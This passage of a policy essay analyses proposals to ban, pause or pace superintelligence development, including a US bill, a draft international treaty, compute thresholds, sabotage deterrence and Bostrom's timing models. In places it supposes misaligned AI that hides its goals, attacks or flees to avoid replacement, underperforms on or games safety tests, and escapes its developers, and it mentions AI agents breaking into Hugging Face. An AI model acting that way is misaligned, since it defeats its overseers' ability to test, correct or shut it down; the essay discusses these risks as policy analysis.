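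Waiting is also risky for the AI, and the risk accumulates. If its developers had a 5% chance each month of discovering its plans or replacing it, the chance of this happening within two years would be about 71%. The forum post *Non-technical strategies for confronting a human-level AI* adds that an early misaligned AI would have its own alignment problem, because it would need to make sure that any more powerful successor shared its goals, and that it might flee if it couldn't.

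But an AI that expects to be replaced is also hard to deter, because it has little to lose. Gruetzemacher acknowledges that such a system might take large risks. Readiness would then help defeat the attempt rather than prevent it.

The objection is still strong if the AI can hide its goals and wait safely. Deterrence would only delay its attack, and the delay would help only if people used the time to find the AI or build better defences. The AI might also notice people installing switches and attack before they finished, which is a reason to install them while AI systems are still too weak to win.

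## What a prohibition would consist of

People who want to prevent superintelligence, rather than prepare to fight one, need a law that tells companies what they may not do. The best-known call for such a law is the Statement on Superintelligence, published in October 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced technology. Its signatories want to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it will be done "safely and controllably" and there is "strong public buy-in". Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who drafted an international agreement to put such a ban into practice, report that tens of thousands of researchers, public figures and members of the public had signed the statement by late 2025.

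Each condition gives a different group the power to keep the ban in place. Scientists might agree that a method was safe while most voters still objected, perhaps because they feared for their jobs. Voters might also want the technology before scientists trusted it. The signatories could leave open how to measure consensus and buy-in, what counts as superintelligence, and what should happen to a company that ignored the ban. This probably made the statement easier to sign, but legislators would have to answer those questions.

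### Permanent bans, conditional bans and pauses

A permanent ban has no end date and no exit conditions. Only a new law can lift it, so in a democracy it lasts as long as legislators want it to. A conditional ban, like the one in the statement, includes the conditions for lifting it from the start. A pause also ends when a condition is met, but usually one that officials can meet fairly soon. For example, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), a bill that Senator Bernie Sanders introduced in March, would stop the construction of new data centres until Congress passes a law to protect the public from AI.

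The practical difference is who can end the restriction. If a pause lasts until a government agency is ready, the president who appoints the agency's head has a lot of influence over how long that takes. The president could shorten the pause by choosing someone who would quickly write weak rules, or prolong it by leaving posts empty.

OpenAI has described an approach that would gradually raise limits on AI's intelligence as safety techniques improve. TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* contrasts this with Sanders's wish to prohibit superintelligence permanently. OpenAI's approach could eventually lead to superintelligence without any single decision to build it.

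### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

A bill from Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, would combine a permanent ban on superintelligence with a pause on AI development. Sanders introduced it in the Senate as S. 5493 on 23 September 2026, and Casar in the House as H.R. 10538 the next day, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*.

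The permanent part of the bill would bar anyone from developing, deploying, acquiring or distributing artificial superintelligence, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. The bill would also ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) lists among these the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions. Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI. But current models already deceive people at times, so regulators would have to decide how much deception counts. A strict reading could cover many chatbots on the market.

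The temporary part applies to any "advanced" system, generally one trained with at least 10²⁵ operations. The Standard reports that nobody could train, modify or fine-tune these systems (adjust a finished model with extra training), and companies could not deploy any they had not yet released, until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had issued its safety rules. Taken literally, this would also stop a company from retraining a released model to correct a dangerous fault, unless the department could make an exception.

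After the pause, companies would have to submit a plan before developing an advanced system and get the department's approval before deploying it. The department could order a company to disconnect a dangerous system from the internet, modify it or make it inoperable. It would also supervise the destruction of any artificial superintelligence. That power would be most useful against a system that met the legal definition of superintelligence but could not yet resist, because nobody knows how to destroy one that could.

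People who recklessly broke certain provisions could go to prison for up to 20 years, and others could be barred from working in the AI industry for ten years. Companies could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* describes as dissolving the company and cancelling its charter. These penalties could deter a company that fears being caught, but they would do less to deter someone who expects a superintelligence to put them beyond the reach of any court. The requirement to submit plans in advance may therefore matter more than the length of the prison sentences.

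Some employees of AI companies support the bill. The Los Angeles Times article *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) quotes endorsements from Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who works on safety at OpenAI, and Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind who was speaking for himself. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the campaign group Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors but wanted "a more measured approach".

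The bill is still a long way from becoming law. It was in committee in November 2026, and it will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current session ends in early January. Sanders intends to revive it in the new Congress. His chances may be better there, because the Democrats won both chambers in the November elections, according to Landes, in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*. Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat and an original backer of the bill, wants her party to take up the ban, the pause and regulation of the industry on its first day in control. But the bill comes from the party's progressive wing, and other Democrats have their own proposals. President Trump could also veto it, and Congress would need a two-thirds majority in each chamber to override him. His Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licensing of new models before release, and the bill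 would require something close to such licensing.

### Defining superintelligence in a statute

Sanders and Casar changed their definition of superintelligence within three weeks of announcing the bill on 3 September. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, their one-page summary, first defined it as AI with abilities that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks", or AI that someone could easily modify to have such abilities. By 23 September, the system had to exceed human performance, not just match it, and do so across "most domains", according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*.

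A model that writes, translates, programs and answers medical questions about as well as a person arguably matches human performance across a broad range of tasks, so the wording in the September summary might have permanently banned products that millions of people already use. The later wording exempts any model that is only as good as people, or that is better at fewer than half of the relevant tasks.

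Even the later wording leaves a court with difficult questions. Beating an average adult at most cognitive tasks is much easier than beating the best expert in each field, which is itself much easier than beating the tens of thousands of coordinated experts in Google DeepMind's definition. Someone would also have to list the domains. If physical skills counted, a system could be exceptional at science and persuasion and still fall short. Elon Musk and Yann LeCun disagreed about whether the Riemann proof meant that superintelligence had arrived. If expert witnesses disagreed in the same way at a criminal trial, the jury could be left with reasonable doubt and would then have to acquit.

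Senator Josh Hawley's S. 2938, a bill from September 2025, includes long-term autonomous operation as well as superhuman cognitive performance in its definition of artificial superintelligence, according to CongressDocket, which summarises legislation. That definition would exclude a brilliant program that only answers questions. A developer could then stay within the law by selling the program without the software that lets it act alone, and customers could add that software themselves.

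Sanders and Casar also cover any system that could destroy or disempower humanity, whatever its scores on other tasks. This part is closer to what people fear but harder to test. Nobody can safely let a system try to overthrow a government to find out whether it could, and a misaligned system might deliberately do badly on a safer test.

Any definition based on abilities also has a timing problem, because developers often learn what a model can do only after they have trained it. If it turns out to be a superintelligence, they have already broken the law, and everyone else faces the danger the law was supposed to prevent. A ban on development therefore needs a limit that people can check before training starts.

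Drafters therefore turn to training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Developers have to plan it in advance because it determines how many chips they need and for how long. Inspectors can estimate it from the chips and their electricity use without agreeing on what intelligence is. LawAI, an institute that studies the law of AI, calls compute thresholds "an excellent initial filter" and recommends combining them with tests of what models can do. Compute is useful mainly for deciding which models to examine more closely, since a large model may be harmless and a small one dangerous.

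The American bill uses both methods. The pause begins at 10²⁵ operations, a threshold the head of the new department would adjust every year, while the permanent ban depends on a system's abilities. A company that built a superintelligence with fewer operations would avoid the pause but still violate the ban, though a prosecutor would have to prove that the system had the banned abilities.

A law also has to define "superintelligence," because federal documents now use "Super Intelligence" for AI in general. A ban that used that meaning would outlaw ordinary AI such as spam filters.

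### MIRI's draft agreement

Scher and colleagues define superintelligence as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Their agreement would limit training, chips and research, without requiring anyone to decide whether a particular model meets that definition. The United States and China would lead it through an Executive Council, which could admit other countries with significant power over AI development. They want to keep the council small so that it can change the rules quickly. But they want nearly every country to join the agreement, because they estimate that a pause by the United States alone might last only about six months before a Chinese company caught up.

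#### Training limits

The agreement would ban training any model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. Training that used between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would be unrestricted. Countries could change both thresholds during the negotiations or later.

The upper limit is strict. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10²⁴. Both came out in 2025, and anyone can download them. People could keep using these models, but nobody could train another on the same scale. Both fall below the American bill's threshold for even a temporary pause. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system, and because they think setting it too high would do far more harm than setting it too low.

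#### Chips and monitored sites

Anyone with more computing power than 16 H100 chips would have to keep the hardware in a monitored facility. Nvidia makes the H100 for AI data centres, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025.

A rough calculation shows what someone could do with a cluster just within this limit. Suppose each chip performs 10¹⁵ useful operations per second, about half its top speed. Reaching the upper threshold would take

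10²⁴ / (16 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 6.3 × 10⁷ seconds,

or about two years. But the same cluster would pass the lower threshold, 10²² FLOP, in about a week. The chip limit therefore makes it hard to break the outright ban in secret and does much less to stop medium-sized training without approval. If someone linked ten hidden clusters efficiently, they could reach the upper threshold in about ten weeks.

The agreement also requires governments to find the chips that already exist. Scher and colleagues point out that the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, so it remains even when new, monitored chips vastly outnumber them. They don't want to rely on voluntary declarations, because the United States and China would each suspect the other of hiding chips.

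#### Verification

Intelligence agencies and police would look for existing chips using sales records, mandatory reports, electricity use, short-notice inspections and information from whistleblowers. New chips should be easier to track, because only a few companies can make them.

Once officials had located the chips, they would check what the owners were doing with them. Running an existing model (inference) would usually be allowed, but training a new one might not be. At first, inspectors would need continuous physical access to tell the two apart. Scher and colleagues hope that engineers can later build tamper-resistant mechanisms into the chips, which would allow more uses with fewer inspections. The United States and China could also each run their own checks, so they would not have to trust an international body.

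#### Research

Limiting only computing power would not stop AI from improving, because researchers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less of it. The agreement would therefore also prohibit research that would advance general AI towards superintelligence or make violations harder to detect. Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea. They want to keep the restriction narrow and exempt specialised work such as self-driving cars.

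Governments can't count ideas the way they count chips, so they would enforce a research ban by monitoring the people able to do the research. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to it. Officials could interview them, protect whistleblowers and gather intelligence on secret projects. Inspectors would also check that medium-sized training runs used only methods on an approved list, since an unfamiliar method would suggest forbidden research.

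These numbers make the task look more manageable than it is because they include only today's researchers. A ban that lasted for decades would also have to cover people who learned the subject later, from textbooks and papers that governments can't withdraw.

#### Enforcement

Inspections can uncover secret violations but can't stop a country that violates the agreement openly or never joins. Members would refuse to sell AI chips and chip-making equipment to countries outside the agreement. If a country still tried to build a superintelligence, members would begin with diplomacy, visa bans and economic sanctions, and could then use other means to "disrupt, slow, or impede" the project. Scher and colleagues compare this to past interventions against countries that broke arms-control agreements.

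#### Conditions for ending the ban

Scher and colleagues expect that a halt might have to last decades. They don't set exact conditions for ending it, but suggest that alignment researchers should first have spent years successfully solving relevant problems, and that experts should agree that their methods would work on a superintelligence. They also want strong controls on misuse and a single, globally monitored project to build the superintelligence. World leaders could add other requirements, such as a plan for unemployment or for preventing a few people from gaining too much power.

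This is more specific than the Statement on Superintelligence about what scientists would need to show, but it doesn't separately require public support. The requirement for a successful record is also hard to reconcile with Yudkowsky and Soares's argument that methods which work on weak systems may fail on a superintelligence. If they are right, even a long record of success would not be enough, and scientists would need a theory explaining why the methods should continue to work.

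#### Limits on running existing models

The draft mainly controls training, because Scher and colleagues wanted governments to act before anyone had trained a dangerous system. They acknowledge that if developers had already trained an AI able to automate much of AI research, governments would also have to control its use, which would be more intrusive. METR's finding that AI has sped up Anthropic's progress suggests that developers may be getting close to such an AI, although humans still direct the research. Negotiators starting from the draft today would at least have to consider limits on how companies run the models they already have.

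### Aguirre's proposal

The physicist Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, proposes such a limit in his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*. He would cap training at 10²⁷ FLOP and running a model at 10²⁰ FLOP per second. The second cap, about 100,000 H100s at the rate assumed above, would limit how fast one system could think or how many copies of it could work together, including on AI research.

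Aguirre wants to stop human-level general AI as well as superintelligence. He is most worried about systems that combine high intelligence, generality and autonomy, and would make their developers strictly liable for harm, so a victim would not have to prove negligence. Systems with only one or two of these qualities would face lighter rules. A company could therefore build an excellent tool for designing medicines, as long as the tool could not start projects on its own.

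His training cap is a thousand times higher than MIRI's. The next table shows how long a cluster of 16 H100s and a data centre with 100,000 of them would take to reach each proposed threshold, using the same assumed speed.

| Threshold | Proposal | What it triggers | With 16 chips | With 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² | Scher and colleagues | Approval and monitoring | 1 week | 2 minutes |
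| 10²⁴ | Scher and colleagues | Ban | 2 years | 3 hours |
| 10²⁵ | Sanders and Casar's bill | Pause, then federal approval | 20 years | 28 hours |
| 10²⁶ | Hawley's bill | Classification as an advanced system | 200 years | 12 days |
| 10²⁷ | Aguirre | Ban | 2,000 years | 4 months |

A training run at a large data centre could break MIRI's ban in an afternoon. Inspectors who visited once a month would arrive far too late, so Scher and colleagues want them to have continuous access. Aguirre's cap would give inspectors about four months to notice a run on the same machines, but developers could legally train much more capable models before reaching it.

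### Britain, the United Nations and the US–China talks

Alex Sobel, a Labour member of the British Parliament, has also proposed a ban. Perrigo (2026), in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*, links his bill and the similar American one to growing fear that powerful systems will escape human control. The British government has refused to support a ban, and a bill from an individual member rarely passes without government support, because ministers control most of Parliament's time.

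In his speech to the United Nations General Assembly in September 2026, President Trump repeated his opposition to what he called a "globalist scheme to control" AI. "We will only encourage superintelligence," he said, according to Common Dreams. He seemed to use "superintelligence" to mean AI in general, so he may not have meant to endorse what Sanders wants to ban. A General Assembly resolution would not bind member states. A binding prohibition would require a treaty or a decision of the Security Council, where the United States and China each have a veto.

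Trump received the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, in Washington the same week. Sanders urged the two leaders to agree on limits that included a ban on superintelligence. His bill would require the new department to work with the State Department towards international agreements. Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee that deals with the Chinese Communist Party, wanted only an agreement on "basic inspections and safety standards", according to Roll Call.

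Khanna's request resembles the first steps in MIRI's plan. Scher and colleagues recognise that governments are not yet willing to sign the full agreement. They suggest starting with measures that build confidence and make AI projects more transparent, as countries have done in past arms-control negotiations. Inspections would be useful under almost any later agreement, including one that only slowed AI down, and officials would learn from them whether they can count the chips before a ban depends on that count.

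## Whether a prohibition would lower the risk

A prohibition would eliminate the risk from superintelligence if it stopped everyone from building one. But governments might break it, careful developers might be the only ones to obey it, and better training methods might make its limits useless within a few years. Even a successful ban would do harm, because people would die of diseases that a safe superintelligence could have cured.

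### Cheating and countries outside the ban

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect a voluntary halt to collapse. They argue that armed forces want the same abilities that would trigger a halt, such as hacking and operating without supervision. Each country would suspect its rivals of continuing in secret, so it would continue too. They argue that even a treaty would be "toothless" without verification, and they expect countries to break it unless someone threatens force.

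MIRI's draft agreement is meant to answer this objection with inspections, sanctions and, as a last resort, action to disrupt a forbidden project. Scher and colleagues agree that a narrower ban would not last, and think one between only the United States and China would hold for perhaps a couple of years before the next closest developer caught up. They admit that nobody can predict how well the enforcement they propose would work. Leaders might have to choose between tolerating a rival's suspected secret project and abandoning the ban to build a superintelligence first.

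A government's temptation to cheat on a ban depends on what it expects to gain. A successful cheater would rule the world under the dominance doctrine but die with everyone else under the extinction doctrine. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that officials who are unsure which doctrine is right would accept a double-digit chance of losing control rather than fall behind. Before the first atomic test, by contrast, the physicist Arthur Compton would accept at most a three-in-a-million chance that the bomb would ignite the atmosphere. A ban would be much easier to keep if the leaders of the strongest countries believed in the danger, but Scher and colleagues acknowledge that in mid-2025 those leaders did not believe in it enough to agree to a halt.

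A ban can lower the risk even if it eventually fails. A ban with a 2% chance of breaking down each year would have an 82% chance of lasting ten years and a 55% chance of lasting 30. Scher and colleagues think that even a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially, though it might also be too short. The benefit depends on what alignment researchers achieve in the meantime. If they achieved nothing, people would gain some extra years of life and then face the same danger.

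### Whether a partial ban favours careless developers

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) lists 14 ways a pause could backfire. One is that development continues in less cooperative countries or among less scrupulous developers. Another is that governments exempt national security, so AI development moves from companies into armed forces, where the public can see less of it and the alignment work may be less competent.

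The earlier formula helps show when this would make a ban worse than no ban. The factor *c* is the chance that someone builds a superintelligence multiplied by the chance that it is misaligned. The next table uses invented numbers to compare a pessimist and an optimist about alignment. Both think a partial ban would halve the chance that anyone builds a superintelligence and leave only careless developers in the field.

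| | Chance that someone builds it | Chance that it is misaligned | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimist, no ban | 50% | 80% | 40% |
| Pessimist, partial ban | 25% | 100% | 25% |
| Optimist, no ban | 50% | 10% | 5% |
| Optimist, partial ban | 25% | 40% | 10% |

People who agree about who would evade a ban can still disagree about whether to support it. A pessimist who thinks careful developers would fail four times out of five should support even a ban that some developers would evade, because careless developers can't do much worse than careful ones. An optimist should oppose it, because leaving development to careless developers would double the risk.

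Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, holds a view close to the optimist's. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the danger depends on how carefully developers train, inspect and restrain their models. He thinks the right choices can make it very small, and he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. His company would lose its main business under a ban, which is a reason to check his reasoning but doesn't refute it. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that no developer is careful enough to reduce the danger meaningfully.

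### Falling computing needs

A limit on training compute gets weaker as researchers learn to train equally good models with less of it. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold each year. If that continued for five years under MIRI's cap of 10²⁴ operations, the largest legal training run would produce a model as capable as one that would need

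10²⁴ × 3⁵ ≈ 2.4 × 10²⁶

operations with today's methods. That is 24 times the level at which the American bill would pause development. After a little over six years, MIRI's strict cap would allow models as capable as Aguirre's much looser one allows now.

The threefold figure is an average, and progress can come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of about 7.2, which equals nearly two years of average progress. Another invention like it, on top of the usual gains, would raise the five-year figure to about 1.75 × 10²⁷.

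Governments could respond by lowering the cap, but they would then have to monitor ever smaller groups of chips. The table shows how quickly this would become impractical at three rates of progress. The slowest and fastest rates are illustrative.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | What a 10²⁴ run matches after 5 years | After 10 years | Time until one chip can do the work of 16 today |
|---|---|---|---|
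| 1.3 times | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 1.4 × 10²⁵ | 10.6 years |
| 3 times | 2.4 × 10²⁶ | 5.9 × 10²⁸ | 2.5 years |
| 10 times | 10²⁹ | 10³⁴ | 1.2 years |

At the threefold rate, governments would have to monitor single chips within three years to get the protection that MIRI's 16-chip limit gives today. Eventually ordinary home computers would be powerful enough to be dangerous. Scher and colleagues doubt that governments could monitor those and think it would be wrong to try.

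Scher and colleagues would restrict research as well as computing mainly because gains in efficiency would weaken the 16-chip limit. If the restrictions slowed those gains to a factor of 1.3 a year, the limit would protect people about as well after ten years as it would after two and a half years at the present rate. But the restrictions would have to work very well to achieve this, and the draft agreement would let companies keep running existing models, which could help with forbidden research. Scher and colleagues also concede that a different approach to AI that needed far less computing power could defeat the agreement.

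Bostrom warns that a ban on large training runs might lead to more sudden progress in AI than no ban at all. If researchers kept improving chips and methods during the ban, developers could use all the improvements at once when it ended. A ban that also covered research and chip production would reduce this danger, but it would be harder to enforce and would need wider political support.

### Verification and the record of arms control

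Nobody has yet verified compliance with a ban on superintelligence, so the evidence concerns the technology and older treaties. Inspectors could probably find large data centres fairly easily, because they need thousands of specialised chips and a lot of electricity.

Checking what the chips are doing is harder. Systems that let chips report on their own use are at an early stage, and an owner might defeat some of them by refusing to update the chip's built-in software. Inspectors would therefore have to visit in person, and governments would worry that they might steal secrets. Even while cooperating with METR's study, Anthropic redacted key evidence from it. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that an AI inspector could examine code on site and report only whether the operator was obeying the rules. They call this speculative, and both countries would first need to trust the inspector.

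A country could also expel the inspectors and start training openly. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would let countries keep their chips so that people can go on using existing AI. This leaves little time to respond, since a large data centre could pass MIRI's cap within hours. If governments instead dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, a country that broke the agreement might need ten years or more to rebuild. The draft's safety therefore depends partly on other countries being ready to act quickly.

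Nuclear arms control shows that rivals can accept limits without trusting each other. In the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their missile defences, so that each stayed vulnerable and neither would be tempted to strike first. Most countries have also kept their promise not to build nuclear weapons, and only nine have them. But North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later.

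Inspections seem to matter, though they don't catch or stop everything. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union signed it while running an enormous secret weapons programme. The Chemical Weapons Convention has inspectors, and by 2023 its members had destroyed all their declared stockpiles. Syria still used chemical weapons after joining.

The world could survive these violations because one more nuclear power or a hidden store of nerve gas does not end civilisation. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, a single successful violation of a superintelligence ban would end it. Uranium was also easier to count, since the amount needed for a bomb does not fall threefold every year, as the computing power needed for a given AI capability does. And few businesses needed nerve gas, whereas a ban on superintelligence would restrict one of the world's most profitable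 industries. The older treaties are good evidence that a ban could delay superintelligence, but weak evidence that it could prevent it for decades.

### Surveillance and concentrated power

Scher and colleagues accept that an authoritarian government could abuse the powers it would need to enforce a ban. Bostrom fears that a strong enough enforcement system could push the whole world towards totalitarianism.

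Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is more dangerous. They say that if a private company built an aligned superintelligence, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in history, with little to stop them from ruling permanently. They add that the American government already inspects nuclear facilities, restricts exports and limits the publication of nuclear research. Laws could define the new powers narrowly, and several countries could share control of them.

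This reply is persuasive for the first years of a ban, when officials would mostly be watching data centres, but it weakens the longer the ban lasts. If some research evaded the restrictions and made dangerous training possible on small groups of chips, a government would have to choose between letting the ban fail and searching offices and homes. People who worry about surveillance therefore have an especially good reason to ask how fast training is becoming more efficient.

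A global ban might also be hard to end. Bostrom compares the decision to lift it to that of a swimmer who intends to get into cold water but keeps putting it off. On any given day, launching a superintelligence would bring an immediate risk and a distant benefit, so leaders might always prefer to wait. Exit conditions like those in MIRI's draft would help only if someone had the authority and the courage to say they had been met.

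### The lives lost to delay

About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. Bostrom argues that an aligned superintelligence could prevent most of these deaths by curing diseases and reversing ageing. He therefore compares building one to a risky operation on a patient who will otherwise die.

His simplest model assumes that people have 40 years left to live on average without superintelligence. With it, they would stay as healthy as 20-year-olds and live about 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that a superintelligence immediately kills everyone, building one increases life expectancy when

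(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which means whenever *x* is below about 97%. The result depends heavily on the size of the medical benefit. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

This compares building at once with never building. If safety research steadily lowers the risk, people might do better to wait, although some of them will die in the meantime. Bostrom calculates the best waiting time as

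*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)].

Here *p*₀ is the risk of extinction if people launch now, and *r* is the rate at which safety research reduces it. The yearly death rate is *m*₀ before a successful launch (1/40) and *m*₁ afterwards (1/1,400). If the formula gives a negative number, the best choice is to launch immediately. The table applies the formula to three starting risks.

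| Yearly reduction in risk | Best wait if the risk is now 20% | If it is 50% | If it is 80% | Risk at which waiting stops being worthwhile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | 14 years | 69% |
| 10% | 8 months | 9 years | 14 years | 19% |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 3% |

The last column shows the level of risk at which people should launch, according to this way of counting. If safety improves by 10% a year, they should launch once the chance of killing everyone has fallen to 19%, more than 60,000 times Compton's limit. When Bostrom allows for people's dislike of risk and their preference for earlier benefits, the waiting times change but many remain short.

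Most of this follows from Bostrom's decision to count only people who are already alive, though extinction would also prevent all future generations from existing. His 2003 paper showed that even very long delays could be worthwhile if those generations count and the delay makes extinction less likely. In his introduction to an online copy of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he stresses that a full judgement would have to include other important factors. In *full speed ahead*, Haggstrom nonetheless treats the paper as an argument for accelerating AI and finds that position abhorrent. He is 58 and fears that AI will kill him before he turns 65, so he is one of the living people whose interests Bostrom is trying to weigh.

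Yudkowsky and Soares answer that a superintelligence would kill the same sick people it was supposed to save. They would rather speed up ordinary medical research with help from AI that is good only at narrow tasks. People who would die before a cure arrived could have their brains preserved in the hope that future doctors could revive them, though nobody has been revived this way. Yudkowsky and Soares also point out that nobody has asked the sick and dying whether they want to endanger their families for a possible cure.

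The two sides disagree less about the arithmetic than they seem to. If the chance of extinction is 99.5%, as Yudkowsky's estimate suggests, a launch gives people an average of seven more years of life (0.005 × 1,400), far fewer than the 40 they can already expect. Not building is then the better choice even under Bostrom's simplest model. For someone who puts the risk at 20%, the same model strongly favours building.

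Medical progress would also change Bostrom's answer. He gives the example of a treatment, available within five years and developed without superintelligence, that cuts age-related decline by 90%. A 50-year wait for safer AI would then do people no more harm than a wait of under ten years would do now. This supports Yudkowsky and Soares's wish to invest in medicine, but Bostrom doubts that such a treatment will come soon, because new medicines need long trials. Old and ill people would still have more reason to hurry than young and healthy ones.

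### Pacing AI development

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wants companies to slow down without stopping. He published his plan after AI agents broke into Hugging Face and AI had begun to speed up AI research. He warns that within six to 12 months, a group of agents as misaligned as those but more capable might take over much of the internet, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars.

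He proposes that outside evaluators work inside each company with the same access as employees, much as some bank supervisors do. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and finally democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. In November he added an outline for legislation that includes speed limits to prevent AI from improving itself without human involvement. He still considers a halt "both infeasible and undesirable".

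Amodei thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to reveal much about dangerous AI. He believes researchers can learn a great deal from present models, so an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Bostrom similarly expects safety research to be most productive just after developers have built human-level AI and before they release it widely. He advises moving quickly to that point and then being ready to pause, usually for a few months or years.

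Scher and colleagues want to stop earlier, before anyone has trained a dangerous model. They argue that waiting would give countries time to build more chips and secret data centres. A late pause gives researchers a better model to study, but that model may be able to escape or deceive them. Anyone who believes humanity gets only one attempt should be wary of bringing an AI that close to superintelligence before slowing down.

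Pacing also requires much of the cooperation that is hard to secure for a ban. Bostrom says the leading company is at most a few months ahead, so it can't slow down alone for a year or two without losing its lead. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Sam Altman supported the idea of slowing down, while Elon Musk said research was unlikely to slow but companies could withhold new abilities from release. Withholding them would protect the public from misuse but would not stop a misaligned model from escaping the company that built it.

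Governments were less welcoming. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown and that the Chinese newspaper *Global Times* described Amodei's plan as an attempt to hold China back. The plan gives China some grounds for suspicion. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei also wants to restrict China's access to advanced chips and ensure that a slowdown does not let China overtake the United States, so Chinese leaders would be agreeing to go slowly while remaining behind.

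Slowing development by a year or two makes sense if alignment is difficult but manageable with a little more time. If it needs decades of work, as Yudkowsky and Soares think, that delay is far too short.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues think countries can restrain each other without first agreeing to a ban. Any government that raced to build a superintelligence would threaten its rivals, whether it lost control of the system or used it to dominate them. The rivals would therefore sabotage the project, and a government that expected this would not start. Hendrycks and colleagues call this form of deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

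Sabotage could begin with spying and hidden interference, such as corrupting training data so that the finished model performs poorly. If this failed, a country could openly launch a cyberattack on a data centre's cooling or power supply, and then bomb the data centre. Hendrycks and colleagues think bombing would probably be unnecessary. They also doubt that a country could protect a data centre by building it underground, which would take three to five times as long as normal construction and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. Rivals could still recruit insiders or sabotage the construction.

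*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) mentions two precedents for this kind of attack, Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's nuclear research and American cyber operations against North Korea's nuclear programme. The second is not very encouraging, because North Korea now has nuclear weapons. The paper says a stable standoff would require each side to see what the other was doing and be able to sabotage it.

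Both requirements could fail. A government might mistake a harmless data centre for a dangerous one, or miss a dangerous project until it was nearly finished. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) supports deterrence but warns that better security could make secret sabotage impossible. Countries could then deter each other only by threatening missile attacks, and a misunderstanding could start a war. If computing needs fell far enough for a project to fit in an ordinary office, it would also be very hard to find.

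MAIM has much in common with a ban. Hendrycks and colleagues want countries to state clearly what would provoke an attack, allow inspections and perhaps build jointly controlled off-switches. These measures would also make a treaty easier to enforce, and MIRI's draft treaty already allows members to disrupt forbidden projects. Hendrycks and colleagues also expect that developers would probably lose control of AI if they let it improve itself at full speed. Their plan differs from MIRI's mainly in that it relies on fear of attack rather than a prior agreement, and they don't intend the standoff to last for decades.

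### Building under strict safety conditions

A law could instead allow superintelligence only when its developers can show that it is safe. Bostrom thinks this might be better than a ban in theory but doubts that legislators could write precise enough standards. Amodei's outline for legislation takes a similar approach, requiring risk assessments, testing and audits.

One of Bostrom's models shows how much depends on the quality of the tests. He assumes that a system's chance of failing each safety test equals its chance of causing a catastrophe, so a system with a 20% risk fails each test 20% of the time. The next table gives the chance of passing three tests in a row, if the risk stays the same and the results are independent.

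| Chance that the system causes a catastrophe | Chance that it passes three tests |
|---|---|
| 10% | 73% |
| 20% | 51% |
| 80% | 0.8% |

Such tests would stop nearly all the terrible systems. But about half of the systems with a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe would pass, so passing is weak evidence that a system is safe enough. A misaligned superintelligence might also recognise the tests and behave well until they were over, in which case even the worst systems could pass.

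A licensing system with a high enough standard of proof would work like a conditional ban. If regulators insisted on Compton's risk limit of three in a million, no developer could get a licence today, because no existing test could establish such a low risk. If they accepted a 10% risk, companies might get licences quite soon. Supporters of licensing therefore have to say how much risk they would accept and how anyone could measure it before the AI system was running.

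## Whether preparing and prohibiting work against each other

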